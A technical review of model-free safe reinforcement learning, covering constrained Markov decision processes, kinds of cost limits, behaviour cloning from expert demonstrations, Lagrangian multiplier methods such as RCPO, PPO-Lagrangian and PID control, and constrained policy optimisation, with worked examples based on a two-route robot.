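# Model-free safe reinforcement learning under constraints, and the use or neglect of expert demonstrations

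## Rewards, costs and demonstrations: the basic setting

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error while keeping a separate measure of harm under a limit. The agent may be a robot arm, a driving system or a program that proposes drug doses. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives one number at each step, the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm at that step, such as a collision or a motor exceeding its torque limit. The designer also sets a cost limit, which is the largest expected total cost they will accept.

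Trial and error causes harm because an agent that starts with no knowledge has to take some harmful actions to find out which ones they are. Recordings of a competent person or controller doing the task could spare it part of that experience, but much of the field has worked without such recordings. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui found that most of the literature has the agent learn while it interacts with its environment. They consider it a major advantage that this approach needs no earlier data.

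### States, policies and value

The underlying model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π, usually a neural network, gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The return is the total reward of an episode, often with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected return of π from the usual starting states.

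Most learning methods also estimate how good individual states and actions are. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses V(s) for the value, which is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) for the action value, which is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Replacing reward with cost in these definitions gives a cost value and a cost advantage.

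An agent can learn these quantities with or without a model of its environment. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes model-based learning as two stages: the algorithm first estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from data, then plans with the estimated model. Model-free learning skips the estimate and learns values and policies directly. The book formally defines an algorithm as model-free if it needs much less memory than the full model would. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a complete table of transition probabilities has ten million entries, while a table of action values has ten thousand. The lack of a model matters for safety because the agent cannot simulate a doubtful action before taking it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides model-free methods into value-based methods, which derive the policy from a learned value function,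 and policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy's parameters directly.

Reinforcement learning methods also differ in which policy's data they can learn from. *Combining Off and On-Policy Training in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls learning on-policy when the policy that acts is also the one being trained, and off-policy when the two differ. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference with two classic algorithms. SARSA is on-policy and updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next, while Q-learning is off-policy and uses the action with the highest estimated value, even if the agent takes a different one. Expert demonstrations come from a different policy, so they are off-policy data, and a strictly on-policy method cannot use them in its ordinary updates.

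### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to add a limit is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) gave the subject a unified treatment. Its setting is general engineering, where a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Safe reinforcement learning uses the same structure, but with a reward as the main objective.

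A CMDP has everything a Markov decision process has, plus m cost functions c₁, …, c_m and m limits d₁, …, d_m. Each cost function has an expected total under a policy, with the same discounting as the return:

J_Cᵢ(π) = E_π [ Σ_t γ^t cᵢ(s_t, a_t) ]

A policy is feasible if J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i. The problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. With a single cost it reads:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

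For example, a robot has to cross a building and picks one of two routes at the start of each episode. The short route earns a reward of 10 and has an expected cost of 40, because it passes through a busy corridor. The long route earns 6 and has an expected cost of 10. The limit on expected cost is 25. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its expected return is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 10 + 30p. The cost stays within the limit as long as p is at most 0.5, and the return rises with p, so the best feasible policy takes each route with probability 0.5, with an expected return of 8 and an expected cost of 25. Under that policy, the short route has a reward advantage of +2 and a cost advantage of +15, and the long route has −2 and −15.

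An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that never randomises. With constraints, the best policy may have to randomise, as the robot's does by flipping a coin. If the robot had to commit to one route, it could only take the long one, for a return of 6. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, for long-run averages with K constraints, randomising in more than K states is never necessary. The robot's problem has one constraint, so one extra action is enough.

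Constraints also make the best policy depend on where episodes start. The essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example in which moving right from the left-hand state earns reward but violates a requirement, while starting on the right builds up credit that offsets this. The agent may always move right if at most half the episodes start on the left, but must stay put two times in three if three quarters do. A policy tuned to one mix of starting states can therefore become infeasible when the mix changes, even though the environment is the same. The essay also concedes that randomised policies are hard to justify in practice, since an engineer might have to explain that a vehicle took the riskier route by chance. Yet requiring a deterministic policy makes it NP-hard even to decide whether a feasible one exists, meaning that no known efficient algorithm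 settles the question in general.

For small problems with a known model, linear programming finds the optimal policy exactly. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear program with one variable per state-action pair, the discounted frequency with which the policy visits that pair. The reward, costs and limits are all linear in these frequencies. A model-free learner cannot set up this program, so it has to estimate J_C(π) from sampled episodes and use the estimate to update the policy. For instance, it can subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost (the Lagrange multiplier) or limit how far one update may move the policy (the trust region).

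### Limits on the average, with high probability, and at every step

A limit on expected cost is a limit on an average. A policy that incurs a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth has an average cost of 20, so it is feasible under a limit of 25. A policy that incurs a cost of 26 in every episode is infeasible, although its worst episode is about an eighth as bad. That ranking is sensible if a unit of cost represents a scrape on a door frame, but plainly not if a cost of 200 represents an injured person.

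Estimating cost from sampled episodes makes the problem worse. If each episode independently has a one-in-ten chance of incurring the cost of 200, about 35% of ten-episode batches will contain no such episode, and the learner will then estimate its cost as zero.

The same policy may meet one type of limit and break another. Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* distinguishes a constraint on the expected value from a cap on the probability that a single episode's total exceeds the limit. Wachi and colleagues list seven formulations, including limits that must hold with probability one, either over the whole episode or at each step. The table applies the main types to the policy with nine episodes that total 0 and one that totals 200.

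| Type of limit | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | average total cost ≤ 25 | passes, at 20 |
| High probability | P(total cost > 25) ≤ δ | passes only if δ is 0.1 or more |
| Total, with certainty | P(total cost ≤ 25) = 1 | fails |
| Every step, with certainty | cost of each step ≤ 1 | fails if one collision costs 200; passes if 200 steps cost 1 each |

The last row shows that a per-step limit does not automatically cap the total. Per-step limits suit harms where a single breach is disastrous. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque on a robot's joint, where exceeding the maximum once can ruin the hardware. They add that such limits are much harder to learn, and that practitioners often enforce them from outside the policy, with a filter that corrects unsafe actions before the robot executes them. The filter needs a model of the dynamics, a safe set fixed in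 advance, or a supervisor.

Some of these types can be converted into others. If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends there, the undiscounted expected cost equals the probability of failure, which an ordinary CMDP can limit. If the cost is instead 1 for every step in an unsafe state, the expected total is at least as large as the probability of any unsafe step, so limiting it to 0.05 keeps that probability at or below 5%. This second limit can be stricter than necessary. A policy that enters the unsafe region in 1% of episodes and spends 20 steps there each time has an expected total of 0.2, which exceeds the limit even though the probability of an unsafe step is well below 5%.

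Wachi and colleagues point out that stricter limits usually reduce reward, as the two routes illustrate. Suppose the cost is always 40 on the short route and always 10 on the long one, instead of only on average. If the total must stay under 25 in every episode, the robot can never take the short route and its return is 6. If one episode in ten may exceed the limit, p can be 0.1 and the return is 6.4. If the limit applies only to the average, p can be 0.5 and the return is 8, but half of all episodes exceed 25.

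### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

The CMDP describes the policy the designer wants to end up with. By itself, the definition does not constrain the policies the agent tries while learning, although the agent acts in the world under those too. Training violations, meaning cost above the limit during learning, therefore need to be counted separately from the final policy's cost.

Suppose one learner in the two-route building starts with p = 0.9 and moves steadily down to 0.5 over 1,000 episodes. Its average p is 0.7 and its average expected cost is 31, so it accumulates about 6,000 units of cost above the limit. A second learner starts with p = 0 and moves up to 0.5. Its expected cost rises from 10 to 25 and never exceeds the limit. Both learners end with the same policy, so a test of that policy alone would give them the same score.

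Few methods guarantee safety throughout training when the limit is on expected cost. The table of methods compiled by Wachi and colleagues lists 17 works that address this problem with an agent learning online. One of them, the DOPE algorithm, has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training. Five more have a guarantee only after convergence, and eleven, including several of the best-known methods, have neither. For a fixed limit at every step, seven of the eight works listed guarantee safety during training as well as after convergence. Kushwaha and colleagues note that guarantees during training typically rest on extra assumptions, such as well-behaved dynamics or a safe policy to start from. The second learner had such a policy. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recorded data avoids violations during training because it does not act until training is finished, but its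 policy still has to be safe when it does act.

### Expert demonstrations and behaviour cloning

An expert demonstration is a recorded trajectory of a competent person, controller or trained agent doing the task. It contains the states the expert visited and the action the expert took in each. It need not contain rewards or costs, and the expert need not be optimal. In the two-route building, a person who always takes the long route counts as an expert, with a return of 6.

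Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use such recordings. It treats them as supervised learning data and picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded state-action pairs. The agent takes no action in the environment while it trains. Starting reinforcement learning from the resulting policy is called a warm start.

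The weakness of copying is that the recordings may not cover the states the policy reaches. A careful driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the data contain almost nothing about how to get back from the edge. When the policy drifts slightly, it receives input that was rare or absent in training, makes a larger error, and drifts further. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, concludes that a low copying error does not guarantee success once the policy runs on its own.

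Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound on lost performance grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it for any cost between 0 and 1 per step. Let the copy disagree with the expert with probability ε on the states the expert visits. Over T steps, the chance that it has strayed at some point is at most Tε. Once it strays, the worst case is a cost of 1 on every remaining step, at most T in all. Multiplying the two gives

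J_C(copy) ≤ J_C(expert) + T²ε

and there are problems in which the growth really is quadratic. Since the bound covers any such cost, it applies to safety. Let the long route take 100 steps, with an expert who incurs the expected cost of 10. The limit of 25 leaves a margin of 15, so the bound certifies the copy as feasible only if ε is at most 0.0015, or one wrong action in about 670. Double the number of steps while keeping the same costs, and the requirement tightens to one in about 2,700.

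This problem is less severe when the expert could recover from the copy's mistakes. If one wrong action adds at most u to the cost the expert would incur from that point on, the total extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5, an error rate of 3% is acceptable for the robot on the 100-step route. However, ε must now be the error rate on the states the copy itself reaches, and measuring or reducing it requires an expert who can say what to do in those states.

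Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the loss from plain cloning need not grow quadratically with episode length if cloning uses the logarithmic objective above, the expert is deterministic, one policy is shared across all time steps, and the set of candidate policies includes the expert's. The loss then grows linearly when each step can earn up to 1, and does not grow with length when the total reward has a fixed range. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, their clones of trained agents did no worse relative to the expert as episodes got longer. The result depends heavily on the candidates including the expert's policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that error grows strongly with length in tasks where the learner sees only part of the state, and suggests that this may be due more to candidates being unable to match the expert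 than to a shortage of data.

For robots with continuous actions, the loss can grow far faster than quadratically in the worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points to evidence that no change to the learning procedure alone can rule out exponential growth. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) prove a version in which the loss grows as 2^H over H steps, even with smooth dynamics. This can happen because, when the robot is off course by e, the copy's action can be off by e plus its own error ε, and the two together can put the next state off by 2e + ε. The result is consistent with that of Foster and colleagues because it allows any copy whose actions are close to the expert's on average, while they require a good logarithmic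 score with the expert among the candidates, which is a more demanding kind of accuracy.

Lazzati and colleagues trained policies to imitate 50 successful human demonstrations per task in Libero-90, a suite of 90 simulated manipulation tasks. Policies that chose each action from the current camera view succeeded 68.9% of the time, while those that used a view from several steps earlier succeeded 94.0% of the time. The earlier view had had less time to drift from the demonstrated states, but drift explains only part of the difference. People opening a drawer also pause at the handle before they pull, and the current view alone does not show how long the policy has already waited.

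## Pricing violations: Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods turn the cost limit into a penalty. They train the policy on its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and raise λ if the cost exceeds the limit. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training, so these methods are simple to build and have become a common baseline.

### From a limit to a price

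With a single cost, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

If π is infeasible, J_C(π) − d is positive, so increasing λ makes L arbitrarily low. If π is feasible, L is smallest at λ = 0, or at any λ if the cost equals the limit, and its value there is the return. Choosing π to maximise the worst case over λ is therefore equivalent to solving the original constrained problem.

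Lagrangian relaxation reverses the order of optimisation. It fixes λ, finds the policy that maximises L, and then finds the λ that minimises this maximum, D(λ). For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. D(λ) is always at least the best feasible return, because a feasible policy's L is at least its return.

In the two-route building, where the robot takes the short route with probability p, the Lagrangian is

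L = 6 + 4p − λ(10 + 30p − 25) = 6 + 15λ + p(4 − 30λ)

If λ is below 4/30, or about 0.133, the best response is always to take the short route, and D(λ) = 10 − 15λ. Above that value, the best response is always to take the long route, and D(λ) = 6 + 15λ. D reaches its minimum at λ = 4/30, where the routes tie, and its value there is 8, the return of the best feasible policy. This λ is also the return gained per unit increase in the limit. Raising the limit from 25 to 26 would let the robot increase its probability of taking the short route by 1/30 and earn 4/30 more.

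In practice, an algorithm alternates between two updates. It improves the policy for the current λ, then moves λ in the direction that lowers L. The slope of L with respect to λ is d − J_C(π), so with a step size η the multiplier update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Taking the maximum with 0 stops the multiplier from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for incurring cost.

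### Zero duality gap

The smallest value of D(λ) can exceed the best feasible return, and the difference is called the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that there is no gap under three conditions, even though the return and the cost are not convex or concave functions of the policy. The conditions are that rewards and costs are bounded, that at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition), and that the policy can use any probability distribution over actions in each state.

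The proof relies on mixing policies. For any two policies, there is a third (the coin flip in the building example) whose discounted visits to each state-action pair are a weighted average of theirs. Its return and cost are therefore weighted averages too, which makes the best achievable return a concave function of the cost limit. This concavity, together with Slater's condition, rules out a duality gap.

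A neural network cannot represent every policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that if it can match any policy to within ε in every state, the duality gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). They concede that commonly used networks mostly don't meet this condition, because they output only the mean of an action distribution and sometimes its variance. They also tested the theory on a grid where the shortest path crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent has to avoid with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they computed the best response to each λ exactly, and shrank more slowly when they took a single policy-gradient step per multiplier update. The agent learned to use the safe bridge with both methods, but it failed to learn the task when the policies were very coarse.

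This theorem equates two optimal values, so, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes, constrained learning seems no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the right multiplier. However, the theorem does not limit the cost of the policies the agent tries while learning, and even the right multiplier does not single out the right policy. At λ = 4/30, always taking the short route also maximises L, and its cost is 40.

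Suppose the robot starts with λ = 0, always plays the best response, and uses η = 0.01. It takes the short route at a cost of 40, so λ rises by 0.01 × 15 to 0.15. The long route, with a cost of 10, is now better, so λ falls back to 0 and the cycle repeats. The average cost is exactly 25 and the average return is 8, but every second policy exceeds the limit by 15. With a smaller step of η = 0.001, the robot takes the short route for nine updates in a row before λ passes 0.133, and then alternates as before. Saving all these policies and drawing one at random for each episode would give a feasible mixture, but the violations would already have happened during training.

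### RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian

Two algorithms apply this scheme with neural networks. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced the first, RCPO. At each step the agent observes the reward and the cost and computes the penalised reward r − λc. A critic network learns to predict the discounted sum of penalised rewards, and the policy shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. The algorithm updates the multiplier λ by comparing the measured cost with the limit. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so that each has nearly settled before the next moves much.

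The critic and the multiplier can use different measures of cost. A limit on average torque, for example, lacks the step-by-step recursion that a critic needs. RCPO therefore trains the critic on discounted torque as a proxy, but updates λ using the actual average. Tessler and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the discounted cost is feasible. They argue that a robot with a torque limit can meet this condition because applying no torque is feasible. The guarantee covers only the policy at the end of training.

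*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* tested RCPO, which adjusts the multiplier, against multipliers fixed in advance on six simulated robots with average torque limited to 25%. With a fixed multiplier of 0.1, Swimmer exceeded the limit at 32.8%. HalfCheetah stayed under it but earned a reward of −0.4, compared with 1,547.1 under RCPO and 2,989.5 without a penalty. On Ant, the same fixed multiplier did almost as well as RCPO. Three of RCPO's six final policies exceeded the limit by at most 1.7 percentage points, and on Walker2d a fixed multiplier gave a higher reward at a lower torque.

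PPO-Lagrangian applies the same idea to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm that removes the incentive for any one update to change action probabilities by much. Later work usually traces it to Ray, Achiam and Amodei, whose *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with costs. The version documented in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the manual of an open-source library, works as follows. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and averages their total cost. It updates λ once, from a starting value of 0.001 and with a default limit of 25. It then estimates the reward advantage A_r and the cost advantage A_c of each action it took, and combines them as

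A = (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ)

Finally, PPO makes actions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

When the robot chooses its route by coin flip, the short route has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 15. With λ = 0.1, the combined advantage is (2 − 0.1 × 15)/1.1, or about 0.45, so the update makes the robot more likely to take the short route. With λ = 0.2, it is (2 − 0.2 × 15)/1.2, or about −0.83, so the update makes the robot less likely to take it. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates at a similar size when λ is large.

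SafePO updates λ with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. If the first batch has a cost of 50 per episode against a limit of 25, the plain rule with SafePO's learning rate of 0.035 would raise λ by 0.035 × 25, or 0.875. Adam's first step is about 0.035 however large the violation. As a result, λ changes more smoothly but responds more slowly to a large violation.

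### Oscillation as a control problem

The cycle persists even when the policy changes gradually, as real policies do, instead of jumping to the best response. Suppose p changes at a rate proportional to 4 − 30λ, and λ at a rate proportional to 30p − 15. These are the equations of a frictionless pendulum, so if we ignore the bounds on p and λ, the probability oscillates around 0.5 and the multiplier around 0.133 without settling. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does.

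Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed this quarter-cycle lag in a simulated four-legged robot. They recognised it as a sign of a badly tuned integral controller, which sets its output from the running sum of past errors. The usual multiplier update is such a controller, with J_C − d as the error. Convergence proofs rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies can then break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) avoids reusing old multipliers by recomputing them at every update.

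Their remedy is the PID controller, a standard tool in engineering, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current excess J_C − d, I is the running sum of Δ (kept at or above 0), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or 0 if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three K coefficients. Setting K_P and K_D to 0 gives the usual method.

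The proportional term damps the oscillation by raising the multiplier while the cost is high and removing that part of the increase as soon as the cost comes down. The derivative term responds before the cost reaches the limit. If the cost rises from 20 to 24 under a limit of 25, the integral term still falls, because the policy is feasible, while the derivative term adds 4K_D to the multiplier. Neither term would help the robot that always plays the best response, since no multiplier makes it randomize.

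Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot with the usual update in most Safety Gym environments. Raising K_I reduced the oscillation but eventually lowered the return too, because λ swung between extremes and left the agent few updates to learn the task. Adding a proportional term damped the cost while the return stayed high. In all four environments they studied in detail, this term reduced the total violation over training for any K_I below 0.1. On one task, a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

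They also addressed the method's sensitivity to the scale of the rewards. If the two routes earned 100 and 60 instead of 10 and 6, they would tie at λ = 1.33, and λ would take ten times as long to reach that value with a step size tuned for the old rewards. They rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Learning was then nearly identical when they multiplied or divided the rewards by 10.

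Other researchers have had less success with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, the mean cost in training was 13.7 with PID, 16.7 with the ordinary update and 19.9 with no constraint. But the 99th percentile was higher with PID, at 83 compared with 64 for the ordinary update. A multiplier that responds only to the mean cannot correct this.

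### How much the update rule matters

The most systematic comparison is by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026). For each of eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotted return against cost. They then compared the best fixed multiplier with gradient and PID updates at two cost limits per task. They used ten random seeds for each setting, for a total of 2,480 training runs.

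The best multiplier varied widely between tasks, as did the return lost for each unit of cost removed (the slope of the curve). On one task, the return fell steeply once the allowed cost dropped below about 20 but hardly changed above that. No update rule was best in every case, and the ranking could reverse on the same robot when only the cost limit changed. The table gives the average return and cost over the last 5% of training.

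| Task | Limit | Gradient: return / cost | PID: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyPointGoal1 | 10 | 6.62 / 9.06 | 22.34 / 27.47 (over) |
| SafetyPointGoal1 | 25 | 22.83 / 25.52 (over) | 24.73 / 30.84 (over) |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 (over) |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,683 / 357.8 | 1,713 / 347.5 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,387 / 27.8 (over) | 3,332 / 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | 2,727 / 323.5 | 2,204 / 376.7 |

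On SafetyPointGoal1 at a limit of 10, PID earned more than three times the return of the gradient rule, but only by incurring nearly three times the permitted cost. The gradient rule's average cost was 9.06, with a standard deviation of 2.46 across seeds, so if the costs were roughly normally distributed, about a third of its runs ended above the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

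These results are weak evidence against PID control itself. Spoor and colleagues tested a single setting with K_D = 0, so the controller had no derivative term and could not anticipate violations. The other two coefficients were 0.0001. A cost 17 above the limit therefore adds less than 0.002 to λ through the proportional term, and about as much again per update through the integral term. On a similar task, Stooke and colleagues used a proportional coefficient of 0.1, which is a thousand times larger. The weak settings Spoor and colleagues used probably explain much of the PID results, although the difficulty of choosing good settings is a real drawback of the method.

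### Remedies from 2026

Three methods published in 2026 attack the lag in different ways. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a correction to the policy update that acts at once, without waiting for λ to rise. Its size depends on how sharply the cost responds to a change in the policy. Let g be the excess cost and ∇g its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. To a first approximation, the shortest step back to the limit has length g/‖∇g‖. If p is the robot's only parameter and currently equals 0.9, the excess is 12 and the gradient is 30, so the shortest step is 0.4, which takes p back to 0.5. CSPO aims to remove only a fraction α of the violation at a time, because its estimates are noisy. In effect, it replaces λ with

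λ + α max(0, g) / ‖∇g‖²

with a small constant added to the denominator for stability. The extra term is large where the cost responds weakly to the parameters and small where a strong push would overshoot. It vanishes once the policy is feasible, so it does not change the solution of the original problem.

On most of nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, though not on HalfCheetah, CSPO had the highest return among the methods that met the limit. It beat PPO-Lagrangian by about 3% on Ant and 9% on PointGoal, and by far more on Hopper, where the returns were 1,692 and 607. Some of this advantage comes from the immediate penalty itself, since APPO, an earlier method with a similar penalty that is not scaled by the gradient, reached 23.1 on PointGoal, close to CSPO's 23.8. Belouadah and colleagues also found that CSPO violated the limit less often and recovered quickly, but they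 did not count violations in the first 30% of training, when an untrained agent may do much of its harm. They note that the method needs accurate cost gradients, which are hard to obtain when costs are rare, and that the best α depends on the task.

A second approach, from *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replaces PID with a more elaborate controller called active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It estimates how far the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier λ, such as noise or the policy's own learning, and adjusts λ to offset that drift. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. If the cost starts steady at 40 with a limit of 25, the target passes through about 36 and then levels off at 25. This prevents an abrupt rise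 in λ, but the method deliberately tolerates violations early on.

Zhang and colleagues report that ADRC reduced how often training violates the limit by up to 74%, the size of violations by up to 89% and average cost by up to 67%, but the typical gain is smaller. With PPO on a task where a car pushes an object, the violation rate was 68% with the ordinary update, 62% with PID and 42% with ADRC. With TD3, an off-policy algorithm, on a racing-car task, the rates were 75%, 73% and 71%. Across the two tasks and four algorithms in their main comparison, training with ADRC still broke the limit between 29% and 71% of the time. ADRC sets one of its coefficients automatically, but tuning is still important. Changing another coefficient from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate on the racing-car task from 20% to 70%.

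Both methods use one price for the whole task. A limit that must hold from every state needs a separate price for each state, so a neural network has to supply them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such networks oscillate even more than a single multiplier. Raising the price at a dangerous state also raises it at similar but safe states nearby, and later training can erase a price that is still needed. Their method, ALaM, adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately. It also trains the network by supervised learning to match an explicit target for each state x:

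target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

where F(x) is the predicted violation from that state and ρ is the strength of the penalty. If λ(x) = 0.2, ρ = 1 and F(x) = 0.5, the target is 0.7. The ordinary approach adjusts the network's weights by gradient ascent, which can change the prices by quite different amounts from those intended.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues combined ALaM with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, and tested it on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. Its learning curves show a better balance of return and cost than those of the other methods, and less oscillation. A version that used gradient ascent instead of the explicit targets oscillated more and performed worse. As the robot's speed increased, the area with high Lagrange multipliers around each obstacle grew, which is physically sensible because a faster robot needs a longer braking distance. The experiments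 allowed a tolerance of 0.1 on the predicted violation because a strict limit made the policies too cautious. The proof that ALaM converges to the best policy assumes that the return is concave and the violation convex in the policy. Paternain and colleagues avoided that assumption by working with visit frequencies, but their approach is difficult to extend to a separate limit for every state.

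## Limiting each update: constrained policy optimisation and its successors

A Lagrangian method raises its penalty only after a policy has exceeded the cost limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed predicting the cost of the next policy before the agent runs it. The algorithm, CPO, uses data from the current policy to estimate the return and cost of similar policies. It then moves to the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. The predictions become less accurate for policies that differ more from the current one, so CPO also limits each update to a trust region.

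### Predicting the cost of the next policy

The prediction starts from an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002. If π is the current policy and π′ is a candidate to replace it, then

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_c(s, a)], with s from the states π′ visits and a from π′

where A_c is the cost advantage under π, and a visit t steps ahead has weight γ^t. In other words, the change in total cost is the discounted sum of the new actions' cost advantages. The same identity holds for reward.

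In the two-route building, where the robot takes the short route with probability p, the cost advantages are 30(1 − p) for the short route and −30p for the long one. If p changes to p′, the expected advantage is 30p′(1 − p) − 30p(1 − p′) = 30(p′ − p), which is exactly the change in expected cost.

The identity needs the states that π′ visits, and the agent has not run π′ yet. CPO uses the states that π visited instead, which gives the surrogate cost:

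J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_c(s, a)], with s from the states π visited and a from π′

CPO can estimate this from episodes it has already recorded, by weighting each recorded action by π′(a | s)/π(a | s).

The surrogate is exact in the two-route building because the robot makes only one decision. Suppose instead that the robot enters a corridor with probability p and, if it enters, hurries with probability q, and that hurrying there has a cost of 40. With p and q both at 0.1, the expected cost is 0.4. If both rise to 0.2, the true cost is 1.6 and the surrogate gives 1.2. If both rise to 0.5, the true cost is 10 and the surrogate gives only 3.6. The surrogate adds the separate effects of the two changes, so it omits the extra cost of hurrying more often in a corridor that the robot also enters more often. The increase in each probability is four times as large in the second case as in the first,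 but the error is sixteen times as large, rising from 0.4 to 6.4.

CPO therefore only considers policies close to the current one. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in state s is

KL = Σ_a π′(a | s) log( π′(a | s) / π(a | s) )

The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The trust region contains the policies whose average KL divergence over the states π visited is at most δ. With δ = 0.01, a robot at p = 0.5 can move p as low as about 0.43 or as high as about 0.57.

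Each CPO update maximises the surrogate return, subject to a surrogate cost of at most d and an average KL divergence of at most δ. Without the cost limit, this is trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning. If no policy in the trust region has a surrogate cost within the limit, CPO uses that update only to reduce cost.

Suppose the trust region lets the two-route robot change p by up to 0.1 per update. From p = 0.2, CPO moves to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the expected cost rises from 16 to 25. It stops there because a higher p would break the limit. At p = 0.8, the expected cost is 34 and every policy in the trust region, from 0.7 to 0.9, is infeasible. CPO therefore reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows, moving to 0.7 and then 0.6. From 0.6, the only feasible policy it can reach is 0.5. Both starting points lead to the same policy,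 but from 0.8 the robot first runs three infeasible policies, with costs of 34, 31 and 28.

### Computing the update

A neural network has too many parameters for CPO to solve this problem exactly. For small steps, though, the surrogates change almost linearly with the parameters and the KL divergence almost quadratically. Let x be the change in the parameters, g and b the gradients of the surrogate return and cost, c = J_C(π) − d the current excess cost, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. The approximate problem is

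maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

and its solution has the form

x = H⁻¹(g − λb)/κ

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the cost limit and κ is the multiplier for the trust region. CPO finds them by minimising the dual function

D(κ, λ) = (u − 2λv + λ²w)/(2κ) − λc + κδ

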